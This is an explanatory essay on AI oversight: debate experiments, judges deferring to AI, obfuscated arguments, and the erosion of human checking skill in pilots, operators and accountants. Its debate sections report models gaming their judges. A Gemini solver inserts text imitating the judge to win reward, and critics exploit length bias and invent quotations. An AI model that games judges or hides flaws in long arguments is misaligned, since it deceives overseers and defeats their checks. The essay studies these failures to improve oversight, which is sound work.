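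The consultancy sessions also provide a small test of the assumption behind debate, that true arguments are more persuasive than false ones. When judges started out wrong and the consultant argued for the right answer, they changed their minds 75% of the time. When they started out right and the consultant argued for the wrong answer, they still changed their minds 51% of the time. This gap could overstate the advantage of true arguments if judges who start out wrong are also less sure of themselves.

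### When the AI is usually right

In both experiments, the consultant was wrong about half the time, so judges gained nothing by simply believing it. A real overseer's AI will usually be right, so believing it will usually lead to the right answer. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, studied this situation with 192 people, who each answered four questions on law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. They could question a language model that was right on three of the four, and they knew that it was right most of the time but not always.

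People scored 55% on their own and 71% after questioning the model. They would have scored 75% by copying all its answers. People got the right answer in 72 of the 192 cases (38%) where the model was wrong, compared with about 82% of the cases where it was right.

In 20 of those 72 cases, the model switched to the right answer during the conversation. In another 40, people caught the model contradicting itself, or probed it in different ways and pieced together the answer. These were real successes at checking, but looking for contradictions wouldn't work against a system that lies consistently.

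Half the participants first saw arguments for both answers, as in a very short debate. This did not significantly improve their overall accuracy, but they did better on the questions the model got wrong. That second result may matter more to someone worried about rare but serious errors, although the researchers had not planned that comparison.

In a second experiment, 106 freelancers had much more time. Each answered 48 questions. For each question, they read an answer from a model that was again right 75% of the time, then did about twenty minutes of online research. They scored between 73% and 74%. The research made them more confident in the model's answers even when those answers were wrong, which is consistent with confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. Some of the freelancers also had a list of AI-written questions to guide their research,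 but they did no better.

An earlier experiment by Samuel Bowman and colleagues had more hopeful results. People working with a model did better than both the model alone and people working alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that, on factual questions, people who held longer conversations with the model were less likely to be right. They suggest that people answered the questions they knew and copied the model's answers to the rest. This strategy works only while people know things that the model doesn't, and an engineer who has stopped writing code will probably know fewer such things each year.

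### What a critic adds

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal tested a simpler kind of debate, which hid nothing from the judge and didn't make either debater defend an answer it judged to be wrong. One AI system proposed a solution to a programming problem or a logic puzzle. A second copy of the system, the critic, agreed or disagreed and gave reasons, and a weaker AI judge then decided whether the solution was correct. In the comparison condition, the proposer defended its solution without a critic. The table shows the change in a score that gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions, so a judge can't do well by approving everything.

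| Debater and judge | Task | Problems the judge could solve alone | Gain from debate, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 12.5% | 14.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | Logic | 28.8% | 15.7 |
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 65.2% | 7.3 to 14.0, depending on the prompt |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Code | 59.0% | 1.4 (could be chance) |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Code | 52.0% | −0.2 (could be chance) |

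Debate helped only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge tested the critic's objections instead of repeating them. In the two pairings where debate failed, the critic was no better than the judge. Judges also did less checking of their own when they had a critic. When gpt-oss-20B judged correctly, it had done its own check in 67% to 82% of cases without a critic and 16% to 31% with one. This looks a lot like how the mammogram readers missed cancers that the software hadn't marked.

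In all five pairings, the debater was better at checking solutions than at producing them. It solved 60% to 74% of the problems, but was right 76% to 91% of the time when checking. The gap existed even in the two pairings where debate had no effect, so an overseer can't tell from the gap alone whether a critic will help.

The judge's ability to solve the problems didn't predict the benefit either. Gemini 3 Flash could solve only one puzzle in eight and gained a lot from the critic, while gpt-oss-20B could solve most of the programming problems and gained almost nothing. This is some evidence that a checker can use good criticism of work it could rarely produce. But it comes from only five pairings, the judges are all AI models, and the puzzles were harder than the programming problems. In a later post, *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026), the same researchers say that debate helps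 once the judge is above a certain level of capability.

Almost all of the benefit came from the critic's first statement, and further rounds of argument changed very few verdicts. A company could therefore get most of the benefit by asking for a single independent critique, as some developers who supervise coding agents already do. However, none of these critics had been trained to persuade the judge.

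### Arguments that nobody can refute

Debate depends on the honest agent being able to find the flaw in a false argument. *Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes a team at OpenAI that was looking in late 2019 for ways for non-expert evaluators to get correct answers from experts. In 2020 Elizabeth Barnes described a serious problem for debate, now called obfuscated arguments.

Suppose an agent defends a false conclusion with an argument of a hundred steps, one of which is wrong. The opponent knows that the conclusion is false, so it knows the argument contains a mistake, but it can't find it. Any step it picks will probably turn out to be fine, and the judge will conclude that the objection was baseless. A judge who rejected every argument this long would also reject some true conclusions that need long arguments. Guan and Hou (2026) note in *When Debate Fails* that a dishonest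 agent can even make a simple arithmetic claim depend on calculations that nobody could finish in a reasonable time.

The PSPACE result doesn't rule this out, because it assumes perfect play. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras) explains that the original theory gave the honest agent an exponential number of computing steps, far more than any real system could carry out. An agent with that much computing power could always find the false step.

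In 2025 the same three researchers proposed prover–estimator debate as a reply. One agent, the prover, breaks its claim into smaller ones, and the other, the estimator, gives each a probability of being true. The prover then picks the claim whose estimate it thinks is most wrong, and the process repeats until it reaches a claim simple enough to check directly.

The estimator can doubt the conclusion without finding the flaw. In the example, it could give every step a probability of 99%. That is right on average, since 99 of the 100 steps are true. A prover that doesn't know which step is false has no obvious estimate to attack. But if the doubts are independent, the probability that all 100 steps are true is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%.

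An honest argument of a hundred steps would get the same 37%. The guarantee therefore requires stability, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the smaller claims must not greatly change the probability of the main one. An honest agent has to find an argument that still holds if one step is slightly doubtful. Mathematical proofs often lack this stability, and it isn't clear how many true claims about AI safety have a stable argument.

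Guan and Hou trained two language models to play this game and report that it consistently failed to produce truthful reasoning. The agents found ways to exploit the estimator or settled into uninformative answers. Guan and Hou attribute the failure to a mismatch between the theory's incentives and what the agents learn in training, and argue that the models' small size can't fully explain it. But both agents were versions of a model with only about a billion parameters, and in the runs without training the estimator sometimes failed to give a valid probability. The experiment shows that the protocol is hard to run with very weak models, but provides little evidence about how strong ones would do.

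### Training against the judge

A system trained on people's approval learns to produce what people approve of, which may include errors they can't see. In 2024 Jiaxin Wen and colleagues found that reinforcement learning from human feedback can make a model's wrong answers more convincing and harder for people to spot. A checker who defers no more than before, still follows the work and has lost no skill can therefore become less reliable, because the work has changed and its remaining errors are the kind that this checker tends to miss.

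Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, followed this process closely with an AI model in the human judge's place. They trained a Gemini model to solve mathematics problems and rewarded it whenever a weaker model judged its answer correct. The researchers could see when the judge was being fooled because they had the right answers, which they didn't use in this training.

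At first the model got better at mathematics, but then its accuracy fell while its rewards kept rising. It had learned to add text imitating the judge or another participant in the exchange to its solutions. Such text appeared in about 90% of solutions by 30% of the way through training, and in nearly all of them by 60%. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

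Adding a critic, which earned a reward whenever the judge rejected a solution, largely prevented this. Accuracy peaked at 74.7% with the critic and 72.6% without it, compared with 77.3% for a model trained directly on the right answers. More importantly, accuracy with the critic stayed near its peak. Developers without an answer key can't tell when accuracy has started to fall, so they wouldn't know when to stop training.

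The critic also learned to exploit the judge. In early runs, it wrote longer and longer critiques and soon won almost every time, because the judge favoured long ones. Limiting critiques to 150 words fixed this, but Kenton and colleagues think exploiting the judge is probably the default result of debate training without such limits. Telling the critic to confirm correct solutions made no lasting difference, because it was rewarded more for attacking them. When the researchers weakened the judge, the critic invented quotations and put its accusations in capital letters, and the judge often accepted them. Letting the solver reply to the critic restored much of the lost accuracy.

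One of their side experiments bears on the assumption that lies are easy to refute, because it found that knowing the truth was much easier for a critic than getting this judge to accept it. The critic soon learned to tell good solutions from bad ones when it was trained on the right answers, but it improved only slowly when the researchers rewarded it for bringing the judge to the right verdict.

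Training debaters to win doesn't always make the judge less accurate. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) found that it made the judge more accurate, after an earlier attempt had found no significant gain. The judge in the 2024 experiment was also an AI model. It is much harder to say how people would fare against a critic trained for months to win them over, and none of the human judges above faced one.

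### The judge's own mistakes

Formal guarantees for debate usually leave the checking to an algorithm that consults a person a few times. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* makes a person the checker and separates how often a check passes a false claim from how often the person carries out the check wrongly. People who have lost practice would make the second kind of error more often.

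To see how much the checker's own mistakes could matter, suppose a false claim has to pass three checks, each of which would miss it 10% of the time even if done properly. Suppose also that the person doing the checks gets 5% of them wrong, always in the claim's favour. The claim then passes each check 14.5% of the time and all three about 0.3% of the time. If the person's error rate rises to 20%, the claim passes all three about 2.2% of the time, roughly seven times as often. This assumes the mistakes are unrelated, which is optimistic, because someone who has forgotten how a piece of software works may make the same mistake in all three checks.

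The debate experiments test whether people, or weaker AI models, can judge answers they could not have given themselves. None of them varies how recently the judge did that kind of work, so they don't measure this effect. A software company could measure it by adding a debate to the test suggested for its code reviewers.

The result is hard to guess, because debate could help an out-of-practice engineer either more or less than a colleague who still writes code. The out-of-practice engineer would miss more errors alone, so a critic would have more to point out. But a critic helps only a judge who tests its objections, and testing an objection to a piece of code may take some of the same knowledge as writing it.

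## Pilots, reactor operators and the cost of keeping checkers in practice

Pilots and reactor operators may have only minutes to take over from an automatic system, too little time for a debate about what went wrong. Their industries have tried to keep people in practice instead. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, explained why this is hard. A company automates a process because a computer controls it better than a person does, then asks the person to monitor the computer and take over if it fails. Operators used to learn both jobs by running the process by hand, but the computer now does that work.

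An experienced operator can move a chemical plant's output smoothly to a new level with a few adjustments. An inexperienced operator overshoots and corrects, so the output swings back and forth. Bainbridge argues that an experienced operator who has spent years monitoring may have become an inexperienced one. When they take over, they can't easily tell whether a swing comes from a fault in the plant or from their own clumsy correction. They also take over only when something has gone wrong, which requires more skill than normal operation.

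Monitoring gets worse too. Bainbridge cites experiments showing that even highly motivated people can't keep their attention on a display that rarely changes for more than about half an hour. Making operators write down the readings doesn't help much, because people can copy numbers without noticing what they are. Operators also find it harder to recall what they know about the process when they don't use that knowledge. Bainbridge worried that the automated plants of the time relied on skills their operators had learned under manual control, and that later operators would never have those skills.

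The paper is mostly argument, and much of it concerns processes that change by the second. An engineer reviewing a code change doesn't have to watch a dial or keep a process stable, but does rely on knowledge gained through use. Some measurements from pilots show how well such knowledge lasts.

### What pilots keep and what they lose

Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots averaged nearly 18,000 hours of flying time. On a normal flight, the autopilot moves the controls, a computer follows the route, and a warning system reports faulty instruments. The researchers took these aids away at different points and watched what the pilots did.

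The pilots flew fairly well by hand. When they approached the airport without the autopilot or the display that tells pilots how to steer, they missed 7 of 48 assigned speeds and 5 of 48 assigned altitudes. With the autopilot on, they missed 4 and 1, and the difference could be due to chance. Only two of the 16 pilots said they ever practised flying without these aids.

The pilots did much worse at navigating without the computer. Six flew the wrong heading after abandoning a landing, and three descended below the minimum safe altitude for the approach. Only one of the 16 got through the exercise without a significant error. They still knew how to tune the radio equipment and fly to a beacon, but they lost track of where they were and what they had to do next. None of them ever practised this kind of navigation on the job.

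In the part of the experiment closest to checking, the researchers disabled the warning system and made instruments give false readings. The table shows how many of the 16 pilots did each thing.

| | Altimeter | Heading indicator | Airspeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Said that something was wrong | 16 | 15 | 16 |
| Compared other instruments | 11 | 10 | 15 |
| Worked out the fault | 13 | 9 | 15 |
| Left the assigned altitude or heading, or came close to a stall | 12 | 6 | 15 |

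Nearly every pilot noticed a problem, though some perhaps only after the altitude alarm sounded. Fewer worked out what the problem was, and many followed the faulty instrument anyway. If code review is similar, an engineer who is out of practice might still sense that a change is wrong but have trouble finding the fault. That would be less dangerous than noticing nothing, as long as the engineer can send the change back.

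Casner and colleagues had no earlier scores for these pilots and no comparison group that still navigated by hand, so they couldn't measure how much anyone had forgotten. They describe an older experiment that partly addresses this, in which Mengelkoch and colleagues trained pilots to a good standard and then had them stop flying for four months. The pilots' control of the aircraft held up well, but their memory for procedures and their ability to keep track of the flight got significantly worse.

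Pilots whose thoughts wandered more during the simulator sessions also made more navigation errors. Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots lose their skills if they daydream instead of following what the automation is doing. But a pilot whose mind wanders during a session will probably make more errors in it whatever their skill, and 16 pilots are too few to separate the two explanations.

### Recent practice against long experience

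Long-haul captains are very experienced but land only a few times a month, while short-haul first officers have much less experience but land several times a week. Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues (2014) compared the two groups in *A Flight Simulator Study to Evaluate Manual Flying Skills of Airline Pilots*. In the simulator, the autopilot failed on the approach to Munich and the pilot had to land by hand.

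| | 27 long-haul captains | 30 short-haul first officers |
|---|---|---|
| Average age | 50 | 30 |
| Total flying hours | 15,020 | 3,374 |
| Landings in the past 30 days | 3.4 | 16.6 |
| Strayed beyond the limits for a licence test | 7 | 2 |

The counts in the last row are small enough that the difference could be chance. The difference in accuracy is much clearer, since the captains typically deviated from the correct path by more than twice as much as the first officers. But the captains were also twenty years older and flew a heavier aircraft, and either might explain some of the difference in accuracy.

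Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016), in *Flying the Needles*, tested 126 randomly selected pilots in four groups, including short-haul captains and long-haul first officers. Whether a pilot flew long-haul or short-haul predicted accuracy better than anything else they measured. Recent practice was a significantly better predictor than total flying hours or time since flight school. Airlines don't assign pilots to routes at random, so other differences between the fleets may contribute. Still, the study separates recent practice from long experience better than any of the studies of proofs, code or mammograms. Its result also agrees with the finding that long experience does not make up for reading few mammograms.

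Haslbeck and Hoermann found manual flying to be fragile, while Casner and colleagues found it mostly intact. Both findings can be right, because Casner's team counted only large deviations and had no well-practised group for comparison. A pilot can become noticeably less precise and still keep an aircraft within 300 feet of its assigned altitude.

Pilots don't always know that their flying skills have declined. In Gillen's *Diminishing Skills?* (2010), 30 airline pilots flew five basic manoeuvres without automation and performed below the standard for an airline pilot's licence. According to Haslbeck and colleagues, the pilots had also rated their own skill higher than their flying justified. A company that wants to know whether its reviewers have kept their skills should therefore test them instead of asking them.

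Most of these experiments measured how well pilots fly, which is producing the work rather than checking it. They show that people can lose the ability to do a job they still formally hold. Only the test with faulty instruments measured whether pilots could recognise that something they relied on was wrong, and it had no comparison group.

### Accountants who stopped checking

Checking accounts resembles reviewing code more than landing an aircraft does. *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (2023), by Tapani Rinta-Kahila and colleagues, describes an accounting firm in northern Europe that kept records of its clients' buildings, machinery and other fixed assets. Accounting practice and tax law spread the cost of an asset over its life in different ways, and accountants have to track the difference. In 2008 the firm bought software that did this and filled in the tax forms. The accountants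 were still legally responsible for the reports, but the software was so reliable that they began sending reports to the tax office without checking them. When the tax office had questions, one accountant pasted in the answers the software suggested.

After seven years, the firm moved to a general accounting system that couldn't do this work. Some months later, clients and the tax office began asking why the balance sheets didn't add up. Nobody had recorded the differences between the two methods, because the accountants hadn't known the old software was doing it. The firm had to call in consultants from the company that made the old software to find and correct the errors.

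One of the accountants had done the work by hand for years before the software arrived and had since forgotten how. Two others had joined the department at about the time it arrived and had never learned the harder cases. So the firm suffered from both deskilling and never-skilling, and the interviews can't show how much each contributed. Tax rules also change every year, so even an accountant who had forgotten nothing would have known only the old rules, much as an engineer who stopped coding two years ago may not know which mistakes are common now.

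The firm had taken precautions. The software could explain its calculations, and one accountant took outside courses and was supposed to teach the others. But the others rarely opened the explanations, and one of them recalled not paying attention during the training. The accountant who had taken the courses left soon after the firm dropped the software. The remaining accountants rebuilt their skills by taking compulsory courses, solving practice cases and reconstructing what the software had done for old clients. By mid-2017, about two years after the firm decided to drop the software, their skills were clearly improving.

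The evidence comes from 25 interviews at a single firm rather than from tests. Rinta-Kahila reports in *What happens when we outsource boring but important work to AI?* that the software followed fixed rules and did not use machine learning, and that the accounting manager still thinks such software is highly beneficial. That view seems reasonable, since the software made almost no errors for seven years. The firm's mistake was to remove it without finding out what its staff could still do.

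### Rules that require practice

In some industries, regulations require people to stay in practice. The *Pilot qualification* rule in the US Code of Federal Regulations bars airlines from using a pilot who has not made at least three take-offs and landings in the past 90 days in the type of aircraft they will fly. Pilots may do them in an approved simulator. Those who fall short must make three more under supervision, including a take-off with a simulated engine failure, and the supervising pilot must certify that they are proficient.

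The rule sets a low minimum and doesn't require pilots to fly by hand. The long-haul captains who landed at Munich averaged more than three times the required number of landings, and about a quarter of them still went outside the limits.

In 2013 the Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates American airlines, encouraged them to have pilots fly by hand more often. Three years later, government auditors found that the agency could not determine how often pilots did so, according to *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026). Halldale's *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis* (2025) reports that some pilots avoid flying by hand because they fear triggering alerts in the airline's data monitoring.

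Nuclear plants have stricter rules. The Code of Federal Regulations requires reactor operators to do the job for at least seven 8-hour shifts or five 12-hour shifts each calendar quarter to keep an active licence. According to Gan and Gan, an operator who falls short must complete 40 hours under supervision before resuming. Operators also practise specified emergencies every year and take an annual operating test. The test matters because an operator could work every required shift without facing an emergency.

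Seven 8-hour shifts come to 56 hours, or about a ninth of a full-time quarter. If a software company required the same of its reviewers, each would work without AI for roughly half a day a week. Nobody knows whether that would be too much or too little, because the figure was chosen for reactor operators.

The European Union's AI Act is much less specific. As Gan and Gan summarise it, Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively and stay aware of automation bias. Article 26 requires organisations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The Act doesn't specify how these people should stay competent once AI does the routine work, or how to check that they could do the work without it. An organisation could appoint an excellent engineer and let them stop writing code,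 with no set date for reassessing their competence.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that long use of AI weakens the abilities people need to oversee it. They want developers to add deliberate pauses and make it easier to follow what an agent is doing. They want organisations that use agents to rotate staff, teach them to recognise fatigue, and preserve their skills in the work itself.

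Those proposals are sensible, but the slogan is wrong about which activity causes the harm. Reviewing code seems to teach people about it, as the Microsoft results suggested. People probably lose skill when they give up the work or approve it unread. Mitchell and colleagues draw on evidence about fatigue, deference and losing track of an agent, as well as lost skill. Rotation might greatly reduce a reviewer's fatigue but do nothing to restore forgotten debugging skills.

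### Why a better checker can leave weaker reviewers

Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, and Eric Gan of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research built a model to work out how much practice an organisation should pay for. In it, an automated checker and a group of reviewers look for the same type of error, but the checker is sometimes unavailable and the reviewers have to work alone. Their skill fades unless the organisation pays for training or has them do some of the routine work by hand.

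The model uses the sensitivity index d′ and assumes that the people and the checker contribute independent evidence. The squares of their d′ values then add:

d′² = baseline + human skill + checker

Gan and Gan set the baseline, which is what people without specialist training would contribute, at 0.25. With the false-alarm rate fixed at 5%, reviewers in the model catch a share of errors equal to Φ(d′ − 1.645), where Φ reverses z, turning a position on the bell curve back into a proportion.

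The formula shows why better checkers make skill less valuable. An organisation with no specialist skill and a weak checker that adds 2.25 to d′² catches about 47% of errors. Adding one unit of human skill raises that to 59%, a gain of more than 11 percentage points. If the checker instead adds 16, the organisation catches 99.1% of errors without specialist skill, and the same unit adds about a quarter of a point. When either checker is unavailable, the unit adds 17 points. With an excellent checker, almost all the benefit of skilled reviewers therefore comes on days when the checker is down, so a manager who expects few such days will pay for less practice.

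Gan and Gan simulated organisations with three different checkers. Each organisation chose the amount of practice and training that minimised its costs plus the full harm from missed errors. The checker was down a fifth of the time on average, in long stretches, and human skill faded by 15% per period. The table shows how many errors each organisation caught after its checker had worked for a long time and then failed.

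| Checker | Routine work kept for practice | Caught while the checker works | Caught when it first fails | Caught ten periods later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest | 100% | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.8% |
| Middle | 31% | 91.1% | 50.0% | 74.6% |
| Best | 0% | 99.3% | 21.5% | 71.5% |

These outcomes are simulated, and Gan and Gan chose the inputs for illustration. A period could be a month or a year. The results show that the effect can be large, but not how large it is in any real company.

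The managers in this model knowingly let skill fade because the best checker leaves the organisation better off overall. Over the long run, the organisation with the best checker misses 8.8% of errors, compared with 15.0% for the one with the weakest. During checker failures, the figures are 41.3% and 23.0%. Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how much harm an error does during a failure and whether errors are more common then. They might be, because a change that breaks the checker could also introduce faults.

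Organisations that don't bear the full harm will keep even less skill. With the middle checker, an organisation that bears only 30% of the harm catches 23% of errors when the checker first fails, compared with 50% for one that bears all of it. A company whose customers would bear most of the harm from a bad change is in roughly this position.

Average reliability can be misleading too. A checker that is down one day in five and one that is down for ten weeks in a row each year are unavailable for about the same total time. Training that starts on the first day of a ten-week failure can still be useful in the later weeks, but if the failure lasts only a day, the checker will be back before the training can help.

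### Holding a reserve

An organisation might instead set a minimum skill level that its reviewers must meet whenever the checker fails. It then has to allow for training time. Suppose the minimum is 1, skill fades by 10% per period, and new training starts to help only in the fifth period of a failure. Reviewers who begin at exactly 1 will fall short from the second period.

| Skill in each period of the failure | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
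|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting at 1 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.73 |
| Starting at 1.372 | 1.37 | 1.23 | 1.11 | 1.00 |

Skill falls by 10% three times before training takes effect, so the starting level has to be 1/0.9³, or about 1.372. At the 15% loss rate in the simulation, it would have to be 1/0.85³, or about 1.63. In general, if a share q of skill survives each period and training takes L periods to take effect, the starting level has to be the required level divided by q^(L−1).

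This sum assumes that no earlier training is about to take effect, that the failure lasts at least four periods, and that the reviewers don't regain any skill by checking on their own in the meantime. The last assumption is probably too pessimistic for code, since Microsoft's reviewers became much more useful by their third review of an unfamiliar piece of code. The accountants struggled for a long time, though, and a firm that had counted on retraining them within a month would have been badly wrong.

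Setting a minimum standard for reviewers can be expensive. If they must catch at least half of the errors whenever the checker is down, the simulated organisations with the two weaker checkers already comply, but the one with the best checker would operate at about 15% above its lowest possible cost. Catching 90% of errors would require about 3.4 times as much skill as the organisation with the middle checker keeps.

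Accepting more false alarms for a while is much cheaper. If the organisation with the best checker lets its false-alarm rate rise from 5% to 20% when the checker fails, its reviewers catch 50.6% of errors instead of 21.5%, with no extra skill. They would also send back one sound change in five, which a company could probably tolerate for a week.

### When skill makes the checker more useful

Better checking tools could sometimes make human skill more valuable. Some tools produce output that only an expert can interpret, such as a long list of possible faults. An engineer who knows the code will get more out of that list than a product manager will.

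In the model, skill and the checker also reinforce each other when an organisation tolerates very few false alarms and catches few errors. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the evidence against most errors may fall well below the threshold for objecting. A little more evidence from either skill or the checker then brings more errors close to the threshold, where further evidence helps most. Gan and Gan show that this can happen only when the allowed false-alarm rate is below about 2.3%, and never when the checker and baseline evidence alone catch half of the errors.

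More seriously, people don't combine evidence as neatly as the model assumes. Radiologists in the mammography experiments often deferred to the AI when it was wrong, and the most experienced ones deferred least. If reviewers defer more as their skill fades, the model underestimates how much skill is worth while the checker works, and so leaves out some of the harm of cutting practice. The model also assumes that the organisation knows when its checker has failed. The accountants relied on software that worked until it disappeared, but a checker can also stay in use and get worse without anyone noticing as the code around it changes.

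Both problems are measurable. An organisation can test the same people with and without the checker, and test the checker alone. If the model is right, d′² for the people with the checker should equal d′² for the people alone plus d′² for the checker alone. A lower figure suggests that people are deferring to the checker or noticing the same things it does. A higher figure suggests that the people and the checker reinforce each other. Retesting the checker on new work would show whether it has started to fail.

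### Keeping reviewers in practice

All this testing requires work with known faults, and in most fields natural errors are too rare to supply enough of it. Gan and Gan recommend planting errors of a chosen type in verified work. For the engineer, one such error could be evaluation examples slipped into the training data. The test also has to include sound changes to measure false alarms.

A useful test takes a long time. Gan and Gan calculate that a test with 100 faulty and 100 sound cases measures d′ with a standard error of about 0.25. At twenty minutes per change, that is 67 hours of reviewing, more than a reactor operator's minimum for the quarter. The difference between an earlier test and a later one would have a standard error of about 0.35. If an engineer's d′ fell from 1.6 to 1.1, they would catch three in ten faults instead of about half, and the two tests could not reliably detect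 the decline. Averaging over ten engineers reduces the standard error to about 0.11, so a company can find out whether its reviewers as a group are getting worse long before it can identify which of them are.

Another objection, which Bainbridge raised in 1983, is that artificially making a computer fail more often to keep operators alert would teach them not to trust it. Reviewers who keep finding planted faults under an AI agent's name may come to think the agent is worse than it is and send back more work that is sound. Telling them afterwards which faults were planted should reduce this. A company could also keep the tests separate from ordinary work, but then reviewers would know they were being tested and might try harder than usual. That makes separate tests better than hidden faults for measuring what reviewers can do, but worse for measuring what they normally do. Neither method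 covers the kinds of fault that nobody thought to plant.

Ordinary practice is the most obvious remedy. Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift, and some would welcome it. At one automated plant Bainbridge knew of, managers had to be there at night because the operators would otherwise switch it to manual. A software company that has people work without AI gives up some of the speed it bought the AI for. Gan and Gan propose borrowing the structure of the reactor rules: a minimum amount of unaided checking, a periodic test without AI, and a supervised return for anyone who falls below the minimum. They would set the minimum by the number of errors reviewers have to catch, instead of by hours.

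Simulation can replace some of this. Gan and Gan cite a review of medical training which found that simulator practice with clear goals and feedback taught specific skills better than traditional clinical training. But as Bainbridge pointed out, nobody can simulate a fault that nobody has thought of. In Casner's experiment, the seven pilots who said they sometimes practised puzzling instrument readings in training did no better with the faulty instruments than the other nine. The researchers suspect that airlines rehearse the same few failures. Sixteen pilots are too few to settle that, but an engineer who is always given the same three planted bugs will probably learn to recognise those bugs rather than to find new ones.

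A company can also rely less on its reviewers. A second checker might take over when the first fails, provided that the two don't share blind spots, but they might, since AI reviewers from different companies tended to notice the same things in scientific papers. The simplest remedy is to wait, because most code changes can sit for a week until the checker is back, whereas an aircraft has to keep flying when its autopilot fails. Reviewers' skill matters most for changes that can't wait, such as a fix for a security hole that someone is already exploiting, so a company could focus their practice on those.

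### A study that could measure the decline

None of the evidence so far shows that using an automated checker makes people worse at checking without it. The colonoscopy study comes closest, but its before-and-after comparison couldn't separate lost skill from different patients or hurried doctors. Gan and Gan propose an experiment that could. Every team in an organisation would get the checking tool, but in a random order, so partway through the rollout some teams would have used it for a year, some for a month and some not at all. The researchers would measure everyone's unaided d′ before their team got the tool and repeatedly afterwards.

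If unaided d′ fell further the longer a team had used the tool, chance differences between the teams would be an unlikely explanation. Changes that affect everybody, such as a new programming language, would also show up in the teams still waiting for the tool. The researchers would also give some teams, chosen at random, extra training to see whether it prevents the decline. In the simulation, the organisation with the middle checker would lose about 0.37 of d′² in one period without practice, while a single test of one person has a standard error of about 0.8. The study would therefore need many people, many cases or several years.

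It could also go wrong in ordinary ways. Teams might start using other AI tools while they wait, and software teams that don't use any may be hard to find in 2026. Reviewers who miss the tool might try less hard on the tests without it, which would look like lost skill. Recording how long they spend on each case would help detect this.

Gan and Gan would also record how much practice people get at work. But comparing engineers by those records could mislead, because engineers choose how they spend their time and the better ones may write more code. A more convincing study would randomly assign some engineers to write code by hand for half a day a week and others to spend the same time reviewing without AI, then test both groups after a year. If both groups kept their skill equally well, the company could let its reviewers stop writing code.
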